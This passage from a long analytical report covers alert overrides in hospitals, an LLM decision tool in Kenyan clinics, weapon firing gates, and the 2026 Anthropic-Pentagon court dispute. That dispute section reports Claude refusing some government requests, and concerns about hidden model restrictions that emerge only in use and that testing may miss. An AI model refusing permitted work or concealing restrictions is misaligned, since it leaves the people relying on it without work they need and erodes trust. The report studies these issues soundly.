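| Allergy, outpatients | 77% | 92% | 6 |
| Duplicate drug, hospital | 52% | 98% | 1 |
| Drug interaction, outpatients | 60% | 12% | 53 |
| Kidney function, outpatients | 78% | 29% | 55 |

The dose alerts had the highest override rate, but clinicians wrongly dismissed only about 10 in 100 of them. They overrode fewer of the kidney alerts but were wrong far more often. A hospital that ranked its alerts by override rate would remove the dose alerts first, although the more urgent problem is that clinicians override correct kidney alerts.

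These judgements depend on the reviewers' standards. Across studies, reviewers found between 0 and 95 per cent of interaction overrides appropriate, and differences between hospitals alone are unlikely to explain so wide a range. Reviewers within a study agreed closely, but they were applying the same written criteria.

Doctors most often justified overrides by saying that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. If a warning appears for warfarin with an antibiotic, a doctor who gives both and orders extra clotting tests has acted on the warning, but the system still logs an override. However, all five of the reviewed studies that examined harm from drugs found more of it after inappropriate overrides.

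### Faulty alerts and false allergies

Some alerts are wrong so often that it is up to their owner to fix them. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 different interrupting alerts over six months at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. Eleven alerts produced nearly half of all overrides. The study left out drug-interaction and allergy alerts, so these were mostly prompts about tasks and paperwork.

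The most frequent alert notified doctors that nobody had verified a new patient's home medicines. It fired about 303,000 times, and staff took no action 99 per cent of the time. Pharmacists and doctors share the task, and the alert appeared whenever a doctor opened the record before the pharmacist had finished. Another alert prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment, but it relied on old diagnoses such as depression instead of the reason for the current admission. A third, about infection precautions, surged in April 2023 around the time the clinic ended universal masking, although the alert's programming had not changed.

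Fixing a few alerts could therefore remove a large share of the interruptions. The owner can't always fix them, because some of the eleven alerts existed to satisfy regulators. Staff ignored those required alerts at least about 86 per cent of the time.

Allergy alerts are flawed in a different way, because they rely on allergy lists that people rarely correct. In the Alabama hospital, Masud and colleagues counted 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023, an average of 11 for each patient who had any. Prescribers overrode 98.9 per cent of them. Fewer than 10 per cent of the alerts concerned the exact drug on the patient's list. In 70 per cent of alerts, the patient had already received the drug that triggered the alert, and in 52 per cent the patient had received it after someone recorded the allergy.

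Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could suppress 52 to 70 per cent of these alerts without endangering patients. The higher figure is optimistic, because an earlier dose shows only that the patient received the drug, and the allergy may have been recorded because the patient reacted to that dose. Prescribers accepted only 1,074 alerts in the year, and 718 of those were for drugs the patient had received before. Suppressing every such alert would have removed two-thirds of the warnings that prescribers acted on. Nobody knows how many of those 718 prevented a reaction, so a hospital should review a sample before switching off this type of alert.

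Most worryingly, the content of an alert hardly affected whether prescribers overrode it. They overrode 98.5 per cent of alerts when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening and 98.9 per cent when it was not. They overrode 98.7 per cent of exact matches. The difference would likely be larger if they were weighing each warning, so habit probably explains many of these overrides. Some could still have been correct, because prescribers who dismiss alerts without reading them also dismiss false alarms.

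### Effects on prescribing and on patients

Alerts can be useful even when doctors override most of them. If doctors heed 5 per cent of 100,000 alerts, they still change 5,000 orders. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies and found that alerts improved prescribing in 58 of them, or 84 per cent.

The evidence that alerts improve prescribing is weaker in better-designed studies. Alerts improved prescribing in 50 of the 56 studies that compared periods before and after a change or followed trends over time, but in only 8 of the 13 randomised trials. Most of the non-randomised studies did not account for seasonal changes in prescribing, and only 2 of the 13 trials clearly concealed which group the next participant would join. Journals may also be more likely to publish successes. These counts also don't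 measure how much prescribing improved, since a trivial improvement counts as much as a large one.

There is less evidence on patient outcomes. The review's text counts 11 studies that reported them, 7 of which found a benefit, although its abstract gives 7 of 10. The benefits included fewer falls and less kidney damage. One of the other four studies was the Philadelphia trial. In another, which tested an alert meant to shorten antibiotic courses after heart surgery, surgical wound infections rose, though the researchers considered the rate acceptable.

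One of the stronger trials tested drug interaction alerts tailored to intensive care in Dutch intensive care units. The alerts reduced the use of high-risk drug combinations and shortened patients' stays in the unit. General interaction alerts did worse, improving prescribing in half of the ten studies where their effect could be judged separately. Tailoring may explain the difference, because intensive care units monitor patients so closely that many standard warnings are irrelevant there.

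All four studies of purely passive alerts reported better prescribing, but none was randomised. Bell, Khimji and colleagues expect interrupting alerts to work better than passive ones, and only interrupting alerts have support from randomised trials.

### Language-model checks in Nairobi

The checks described so far depend on coded entries, such as a drug name or a test result. A large language model can also read a clinician's free-text notes and comment on the diagnosis or a missing examination. The best evidence on such checks in routine care comes from Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship.

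*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes the first version of Penda's tool, AI Consult, in which clinicians pressed a button and chose one of four kinds of feedback. They used it in only about 60 per cent of visits and often did not act on good advice. In January 2025 Penda introduced a version that runs in the background on every visit, which Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) evaluated in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*.

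The new version checks the notes whenever the clinician moves out of an important field, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks moderate concerns that the clinician can choose to view. A red alert opens a message that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. It is a soft stop because the clinician can then continue without changing anything.

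The owner sets this gate's threshold in words. Penda wrote instructions and examples for OpenAI's GPT-4o model, including an instruction to always give a red alert when vital signs were missing. At first the model also gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. The gaps were real, but filling them all would have changed the clinic's work too much, so Penda made the instructions more lenient. The process uses no probability of harm, so it is hard to say what ratio of losses the threshold reflects.

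Timing needed as much work as the threshold. In an early design, the model ran only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and felt awkward changing it.

Korom and colleagues compared 57 clinicians who had the tool with 49 who did not, across nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Doctors rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each belonged to. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. About 7 fewer visits in every 100 had a treatment error.

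OpenAI funded the study, supplied the model and selected the raters, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper. The raters saw only the written record, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. Those clinicians also spent more time on each visit, a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0. Among patients who answered a follow-up call, 3.8 per cent in the AI group and 4.3 per cent in the other group did not feel better, a difference that chance could easily explain.

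Raters found a treatment error in 34 per cent of visits that ended green for treatment, compared with 54 per cent for yellow and 68 per cent for red. They often disagreed about what counted as an error, so part of the 34 per cent may be a matter of opinion. Even so, a clinician who takes green as permission to stop checking would miss many errors. Experiments on automation bias examine this risk.

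A later randomised trial measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 Penda clinicians between April and July 2025. Treatment failure, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms or an unplanned transfer to emergency care, occurred within 14 days in 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the others.

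After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the margin of error ranged from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The adjustment matters because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 23 per cent of the patients in the AI group but only 9 per cent of the controls.

The two studies are compatible. Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2 to 1 per cent. If failures had fallen by 13 per cent, as treatment errors did in the earlier study, a trial would have needed roughly 90,000 patients to detect the change reliably. The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a small one. Reviewers again gave higher ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool, and this time the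 median visit took 11 minutes in both groups.

A small average effect can include large benefits for a few people. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports that Njeri, a clinical officer, credits the tool with leading her to an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Such a case would barely change a failure rate based on thousands of cases of cough and fever.

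Six Kenyan family doctors also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. They rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The reviewers thought the clinician's decision was justified in only 284 cases. In many studies of drug alerts, by contrast, the warnings were poor and clinicians were right to override them.

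Turning red into a hard stop would take away the clinician's chance to reject bad advice, which occurred 42 times per 1,000 alerts. That is about twice the rate of treatment delays that ended the Philadelphia trial, which was 21 per 1,000, though the comparison is rough because bad advice does not always delay treatment.

Both studies come from one network with unusually strong quality control, and the model they used is now old. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, the Gates Foundation paid for the trial and the health organisation PATH sponsored it, so it had more independent backing than the first study. Some of the trial's authors do work for Penda, however. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) reports that there is little evidence on the safety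 of such tools in poorer settings.

### Designing the override

Most systems require prescribers to give a reason for overriding an alert before the order goes through. In principle, this makes the prescriber think again and helps the owner learn what is wrong with the alert. In Alabama, prescribers gave "Interaction noted, will take precautions" for 43 per cent of overrides, and physicians there told the researchers informally that they often pick a meaningless reason, such as the default. But for 469 overrides, prescribers said the allergy record was incorrect, and each of those reports could prompt someone to correct the record and prevent later false alerts. The evidence on stated reasons is observational, so it is unclear whether requiring them reduces bad overrides.

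A second person is slower but can supply judgement that the prescriber lacks. The Philadelphia trial compared the near-hard stop with an arrangement that used pharmacists, and its ten-minute measure probably understated how well they worked. Both hospitals later went back to using pharmacists, who phoned the prescriber about each order for the two drugs. According to Penn Medicine, about 300 patients a year still received both, sometimes for good reason, as with some patients who have HIV.

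An emergency bypass lets the prescriber go ahead alone when waiting would be dangerous. The near-hard stop had a kind of bypass, and it is the only one of these override designs tested in a randomised trial described here. The bypass was made inconvenient to discourage casual use, but this also slowed clinicians whose patients could not wait. The London hospital's clot-risk alert had an "emergency override" button that prescribers had to select for each drug. One prescriber recalled entering a long list and forgetting the button for a single item. The order was blocked without anyone noticing, and the prescriber later learned from a colleague that the patient's potassium had never been prescribed. A safer version would cover the whole list at once and show clearly which orders had not gone through.

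With a later audit, the order goes ahead and somebody reviews the override afterwards. Penda came closest to testing this. It tracked how often each clinician's visits ended with an unresolved red alert, told clinicians how they ranked among their colleagues and offered coaching. The share of such visits fell from 35–40 per cent to 20 per cent. The software also ran silently for a second group of clinicians, logging alerts they could not see, and their share stayed at about 40 per cent.

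The audit cannot explain all of the improvement, because Penda also made the software faster and the alerts more reliable at about the same time. But among the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved, the rate got worse towards the end. The 2026 trial added no incentives to follow the advice, which may be one reason clinicians there so often followed it only in part.

Penda's measure counts every unresolved red alert against the clinician, even when the clinician was right and the model wrong. Clinicians could therefore improve their ranking by doing whatever the software advises. This flaw matters more as the stakes rise. A record of overrides can also have legal consequences, as it did for a Tennessee nurse whom prosecutors charged after she overrode a drug cabinet and gave a patient the wrong drug. A fairer audit would have reviewers judge a sample of overrides, based on what the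 clinician knew at the time, and a sample of cases where the clinician complied. Without the second sample, the audit would miss patients who went without a drug because their doctor obeyed a mistaken alert.

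## Weapons that can withhold fire

A doctor whose prescription is blocked by mistake can usually phone a pharmacist, but a soldier whose weapon will not fire may have only a few seconds to respond.

A weapon's gate can check whether someone with the proper authority ordered the shot, whether the shot is likely to hit, or whether the law allows an attack on the target. Passing one test reveals little about the others, since an authorised shot can still miss and an accurate one can kill a surrendering soldier.

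### Authorisation: locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon. The crew cannot arm the weapon until they enter a code, which higher command releases with the order to use it. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for the American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces, some of which were kept on allied bases under a light American guard. Later versions lock up after several wrong codes, so a thief cannot try every code. The right code unlocks a PAL whatever the target is and whether or not the order is lawful.

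Nuclear engineers want a weapon that always works when the proper authority orders it and never works otherwise. These aims conflict. Suppose a firing circuit responds to 99 per cent of genuine orders and to 1 per cent of accidents such as a fire or a crash. If the weapon needs signals from two independent circuits, it fires in only 0.01 per cent of accidents but fails on about 2 per cent of genuine orders. If either circuit is enough, it fails on only 0.01 per cent of orders but fires in about 2 per cent of accidents. Requiring any two of three circuits reduces both error rates to about 0.03 per cent, but only if the circuits fail independently, and a fire could damage all three at once.

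Military commanders have often worried more about a weapon that fails to work than about one fired without permission. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said that in the 1970s the US Air Force kept the missiles' launch codes set to eight zeros so that the codes would never delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. British missile submarines do not need a code from shore, because an attack that destroyed the government could also stop the code from arriving. Several officers on board must act together to launch.

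### A likely hit: the SMASH rifle sight

The Israeli company Smart Shooter makes SMASH, a computerised rifle sight that can hold back a shot until it is likely to hit. The soldier picks a target in the sight, locks on to it with a button, then squeezes and holds the trigger. The computer tracks the target, predicts where it will be when the bullet arrives, and releases the shot only when the rifle points there. The soldier can cancel the shot by letting go of the trigger, and can also fire the rifle without the computer's help. The British Army bought 225 of the sights in 2023, mainly for shooting down small drones.

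SMASH does not assess whether a target is lawful, so it will release a well-aimed shot at a farmer just as it would at a drone.

Better aim can still protect bystanders. Suppose soldiers hit with 20 per cent of their shots without the sight and 80 per cent with it, and keep firing until they hit. They fire an average of 5 shots per hit without the sight and 1.25 with it, so stray bullets fall from 4 per hit to 0.25. But if they choose the wrong person 2 per cent of the time, they hit the wrong person in 2 of every 100 engagements, with or without the sight. If they have time for only one shot each, the sight raises the number of wrong people hit from 0.4 to 1.6 per 100 engagements.

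### Lawfulness: the ethical governor and MinAI

The laws of war require soldiers to distinguish military targets from civilians, and forbid attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. A gate that checked both rules would need to recognise what is in the target area and weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage.

In the late 2000s, the roboticist Ronald Arkin designed an "ethical governor" for armed robots. When the robot's software proposes an attack, the governor checks it against coded versions of the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders on when to shoot. It permits fire only if no rule forbids the attack and at least one rule requires it. Because the proposal comes from software, the governor is not a permission gate on a human action, but a similar check could control whether a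 soldier's weapon fires.

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, call the governor the most advanced prototype of its kind but think reasoning about everything that is ethically permissible, including proportionality, is prone to difficulty. They propose a much narrower gate called "MinAI" (minimally-just AI). A person chooses the target as usual, but the weapon aborts the attack and records the event if it detects a protected symbol such as the Red Cross, a protected site or a sign of surrender that the planners did not expect.

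MinAI would only stop an attack that a person had ordered. Its mistakes can spare a lawful target or let a bad order through, but they cannot start an attack. The ethical governor can make a worse mistake, because a robot that relies on it might attack someone no human chose. This is a good reason to prefer the narrower design, though troops who needed the strike could still die if MinAI wrongly withheld it.

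Galliott and Scholz argue that the technology exists and that armies should start testing it in conventional weapons. One of their examples is a guided bomb that hits a railway bridge just as a passenger train crosses. They report no trial of a MinAI weapon, so their case relies on argument and image-recognition experiments.

### How MinAI could fail

Few ordered strikes are likely to involve unexpected protected sites or people, so even a low rate of recognition errors could make most of MinAI's aborts mistaken, as with the detectors for drunk drivers. Accepting those mistakes could still be worthwhile for strikes on bridges, which an air force can usually repeat an hour later, but perhaps not for strikes meant to stop an attack on troops. The same weapon may therefore need different thresholds for different missions.

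An enemy can also cause recognition errors. Galliott and Scholz describe an experiment in which researchers altered stop signs so that a neural network classified every one as a speed-limit sign. A second team tested the same kind of signs on detectors, which have to find a sign in a scene before classifying it, and the detectors were right every time. Galliott and Scholz find this reassuring but call for more research. By the end of 2018, however, *ShapeShifter* had reported printed stop signs that fooled a detector too.

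Recognising a symbol also helps only when the symbol is visible. One night in October 2015, a US gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew believed they were firing at a different building. A check against a list of protected locations, which MinAI could also use, would have been more likely to stop them. The hospital was already on the US military's no-strike list, but the crew had taken off without the list. Designers of such a gate would therefore have to decide what the weapon does when its list is missing.

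Signs of surrender are probably even harder for a weapon to recognize. A hospital stays in one place and can have a large emblem on its roof, but a surrendering soldier may raise his hands for two seconds behind a wall. Galliott and Scholz accept that some of their constraints are more difficult than others, and suggest beacons as one way to signal surrender.

Enemies might also paint a red cross on an ammunition store. Suppose weapons detect 100 genuine emblems and 10 false ones, so 91 per cent are genuine. If the enemy learns that weapons withhold fire on the emblem, and puts up 900 false ones instead of 10, only 10 per cent are genuine. Commanders would then be tempted to switch off the check, which would leave real hospitals without its protection.

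Galliott and Scholz reply that such deception is illegal, that forces could ask the Red Cross whether a marked site is real, and that MinAI reacts only to protected objects the planners did not expect. Planners who have established that an emblem is false can therefore still order the attack. This deals with much of the problem, but if the planners are wrong about the emblem, they have already set the weapon to ignore the evidence that would have corrected them.

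The third danger is that soldiers treat a strike as approved because the weapon did not block it. MinAI covers only a short list of protected things, and most civilians carry no emblem for it to recognise. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 proposed strikes would be unlawful, and that only 2 of the 10 involve something MinAI is built to recognise. If soldiers alone catch 60 per cent of each kind, 4 unlawful strikes go ahead. Adding a gate that stops 90 per cent of the recognisable ones reduces this to about 3.3. But if soldiers assume that the weapon would block any unlawful strike, and their catch rate falls to 50 per cent as a result, the total is 4.1, slightly worse than with no gate.

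### When no reply counts as evidence: the 2003 Tornado

On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. In 2004, the Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Tornado's flight path matched the broad criteria for such missiles.

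The battery also sent the aircraft an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically with a code, but received no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide. They believed a missile was heading for them and fired in self-defence. The board thought the Tornado's IFF equipment had probably lost power without the pilots knowing.

A valid identification friend or foe (IFF) reply from an aircraft vetoes a battery's fire. If the aircraft's IFF equipment fails, the gate fails open, and the battery can fire on the people on board. Under the general rule for defaults, that makes sense only if contacts that don't reply are very often hostile.

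How often they are depends on what is in the sky. Suppose 1 per cent of friendly aircraft fail to answer and hostile ones never do. If 1 in 10 approaching objects is hostile, one that stays silent has a 92 per cent chance of being hostile. If 1 in 10,000 is, the chance is only about 1 per cent:

$$\frac{0.0001 \times 1}{0.0001 \times 1 + 0.9999 \times 0.01} \approx 1\%$$

Iraq fired missiles at Kuwait in 2003, but its air force stayed on the ground while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, pointed out in 2005 that with so many friendly flights, even a very rare failure could lead to a shootdown. On 2 April 2003, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

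Besides the missing reply, the Patriot crew had the computer's classification, but that was also weak evidence. The board found that the crew's training had focused more on reacting quickly to typical threats than on spotting false alarms. MinAI has a similar weakness. The weapon cannot distinguish a hospital whose emblem has blown down from a building that never had one, so a missing emblem should count for very little.

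### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Galliott and Scholz want governments to decide what a weapon should refuse to do, through the legal reviews that a treaty already requires for new weapons. When armed forces buy general-purpose AI from a company, the supplier may set limits of its own. In 2026 such limits led to a court battle between Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

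The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the facts both sides accepted. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic allowed the Pentagon some uses that it denied to ordinary customers, such as offensive cyber operations, but its terms always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

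Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that current AI was not reliable enough for weapons that select and attack targets without a person, though such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. He objected to mass surveillance mainly because he considered it incompatible with democratic values. Where it is legal, he argued, the law has not caught up with what AI can do.

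The Pentagon set a deadline of 27 February 2026. On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk". The Pentagon then formalized the designation under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

### Contract terms, trained refusals and a remote switch

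The government accused Anthropic of seeking an "operational veto", the power to stop a military operation. A supplier could have this power in several ways, and the two sides often argued without distinguishing between them.

Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, described Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon as purely contractual. The company could not enforce it technically or see how the Pentagon used the model. Like a suspended driving licence, such a contract forbids an act but puts nothing in the machine to stop it. It can still influence a commander who does not want to break an agreement or lose a supplier.

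Anthropic trains Claude to decline some requests, and this is a real gate because the user then has to do without the answer or find it elsewhere. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin's order notes that the agency was not using Claude Gov, the version for national security users, and that Anthropic worked to fix the problem. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives requests risk scores, but the monitor cannot block requests and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

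In March the Pentagon official Emil Michael, who had led the negotiations with Anthropic, warned in a memo that the company could remotely disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it had no access to models on the Pentagon's systems, and that changing a delivered model means training a new one to replace it. Lin found that the government had offered nothing to rebut this evidence and had backed away from Michael's claim.

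At the appeal hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, repeated that the company could not alter its tools without the military's permission and did not want to second-guess military operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Courthouse News' *DC Circuit slams Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic as overreach* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas asked why Anthropic could not build its ban on autonomous warfare into the model. Dunbar answered that this was not yet possible because the model would have to determine whether a person was involved in the decision. A request to rank ten targets looks the same to the model whether the answer will go to an officer or a missile launcher.

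The government's better argument was about refusals it could not find in advance. Its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the court that the Pentagon no longer trusted Anthropic not to build its red lines into the model in a way that emerged only in use. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new model before they approve it, but these tests can miss a rare restriction. If a hidden restriction affected 1 in 10,000 military requests, a test with 3,000 typical requests would miss it 74 per cent of the time. Testers would need about 30,000 requests to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

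Every large AI model has this problem, and the government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government said Anthropic was different because the Pentagon no longer trusted it. Someone who thinks a supplier might act on its principles during a war has some reason to worry about its openly stated limits. But a company that planned to hide restrictions in its product would have had little reason to spend months negotiating over them in the open.

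### The missile-defence exchange

A conversation about missile defence badly damaged relations between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reports that in early December 2025 Michael asked Amodei to imagine that hypersonic missiles were flying towards the United States and Claude could help stop them. Michael asked whether Anthropic would refuse because of its ban on autonomous weapons.

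People familiar with the administration's side said Amodei answered that the Pentagon should contact Anthropic during the attack. People familiar with Anthropic's side said the company had offered an exception for missile defence. A spokesman called the Pentagon's version "patently false" and said every draft of the contract would have allowed this use. Michael later said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call in real time for permission to make an exception.

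Nobody has published a recording, so it is impossible to tell which account is right. Both could be partly true if Amodei gave a poor answer in the meeting and the company's drafts were more generous. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policies.

The Pentagon's alarm is easy to understand if Michael's account is accurate. An official told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." Phoning a supplier refers the decision to them, and a missile may arrive before anyone answers. The supplier would also know less about the attack than the officers tracking it.

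A second incident added to the distrust. After the US raid in January that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, an Anthropic employee asked Palantir, a defence software company, about Claude's role. A Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied having expressed concern, and Lin noted that the company had done nothing to stop this use of Claude and had told the Pentagon it did not object.

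### Two courts and two laws

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. She held that the law was aimed at covert acts, and that stubbornly insisting on contract terms did not make a company an adversary. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids. The government had also given the company no chance to respond beforehand, she found.

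Some of the government's conduct counted against it. The Pentagon had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude, which implied that the model was essential. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. Both sides agreed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and Lin did not say otherwise. The case was about the much broader measures the Pentagon took instead.

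On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the government in the other case. The law at issue covers the risk that someone may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce unwanted functions or "otherwise manipulate" it. The passages the judges debated do not use the word "adversary". According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority read "manipulate" as covering skilful control of any kind, even without a bad motive, so Anthropic's reasons for its actions did not matter.

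Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks government users requested, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. He also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing military operation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. The majority rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a term it considered essential. It left the president and the defence secretary to balance the risks.

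Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She argued that the majority's reading makes a supply chain risk of any contractor able and willing to enforce limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, thinks this will make companies wary of defence work.

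The two rulings interpret different laws, so both can stand, but they disagree about why the Pentagon acted. The majority's concern fits trained refusals best, because these can stop a task without warning. It fits contract terms less well, because a commander could break the contract in an emergency and Claude Gov could not detect the breach. Henderson's objection is strongest for those terms, which Anthropic had stated openly and the Pentagon had accepted in its earlier agreements.

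On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company argues the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

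### Who should set a weapon's limits

One argument against a supplier's veto is that it is undemocratic. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that it should not become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations", because those who set the terms of war should answer to the public. Voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon, but not a company's directors. The supplier may also share none of the consequences that stopping an operation has for the soldiers relying on it.

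The case for supplier limits is strongest where the supplier knows more than the customer. A crane's maker states the heaviest load the crane can lift, and nobody regards this as a veto over how the building site is run. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons is similar to the extent that it reflects how often Claude makes mistakes. Even Katsas asked the government's lawyer what was wrong with restricting a model because it was too unreliable to choose which bombs to drop. The Pentagon could answer that it also tests the models and knows the alternatives to using them.

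The limit on surveillance is harder to defend on these grounds, because it depends mostly on a judgement about what a democracy should allow. An AI company has no special expertise in that, though it is free to decide what work it will do. If the law has fallen behind the technology, as Amodei argues, Congress can fix it for every supplier at once. Otherwise a limit lasts only until the Pentagon finds a company that does not insist on it, and Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many to choose from.

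People who rely on a system need to know its limits before an emergency, whoever sets them. The pilots at Warsaw were already on the runway when they discovered that they could not override their braking lock. A buyer who knows that a model will refuse certain tasks can test for this, keep another system ready or buy elsewhere. The parties also need to agree on exceptions in advance. If the contract already permits missile defence, as Anthropic says its drafts did, nobody has to call for permission during an attack.

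## Automation bias and reduced care

Soldiers who assume that their weapon would block any unlawful strike may check targets less carefully, and the same can happen to anyone whose actions pass through a gate. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. An owner can test a gate's accuracy before installing it, but not how carefully people will work once they are used to it.

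### Omission and commission, reliance and compliance

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA on five experiments, distinguishes two errors. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong warning or instruction without checking it, or despite better information that contradicts it. A doctor makes an omission error by ordering ten times the right dose and carrying on because no alert appeared, and a commission error by cancelling a safe drug because of a false alert.

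The engineer Joachim Meyer distinguished two responses to a warning system (Meyer, *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*). Compliance means acting when the system gives a warning, and reliance means taking no action when it gives none. Too much compliance leads to commission errors, and too much reliance leads to omission errors (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, 2009). A person can show one without the other. Alert fatigue reduces compliance, but a doctor who dismisses every alert may still assume all is well when no alert appears.

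A gate mainly leads to omission errors. The initiator has already chosen the action and wants it to go ahead, so they have a reason to look for the gate's mistake when it refuses but not when it approves. Most gates also approve without a message that the initiator could question.

Suppose doctors write 1,000 orders, of which 20 are harmful. The gate catches 18 of the harmful orders and wrongly flags 49 safe ones. It passes the other 933, of which 931 are safe, so an order it passes is safe 99.8 per cent of the time. The gate accounts for little of that figure, because 98 per cent of orders would be safe without it. The doctors may never hear about the two harmful orders it misses, since the patients may fall ill days later in someone else's care.

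Doctors may also treat the absence of an alert as a second opinion that agrees with their own. But a program that checks for drug interactions provides no evidence about whether the diagnosis is right. Even a language model that reads the whole record can be informative on one question and useless on another. In the Kenyan clinics described earlier, Korom and colleagues found diagnostic errors in 20.5 per cent of visits that ended green for diagnosis and 46.2 per cent of those that ended red. For the choice of tests, the error rates were 30.7 per cent for green and 29.4 per cent for red, so a green result was no evidence that the clinician had chosen the right tests.

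Those clinicians did pay attention to approvals. An early version of the tool displayed nothing when the model found no problems, so clinicians paused in case an alert was coming. Penda added the green tick so that they wouldn't have to wait.

### When two checks are worse than one

Let $m$ be the share of harmful errors that the initiator misses without a gate, and $g$ the share that the gate misses. If their misses are independent and the initiator heeds every correct refusal, the share that gets past both is $m \times g$. For example, if the initiator misses 5 per cent and the gate misses 10 per cent, 0.5 per cent of harmful errors get past both.

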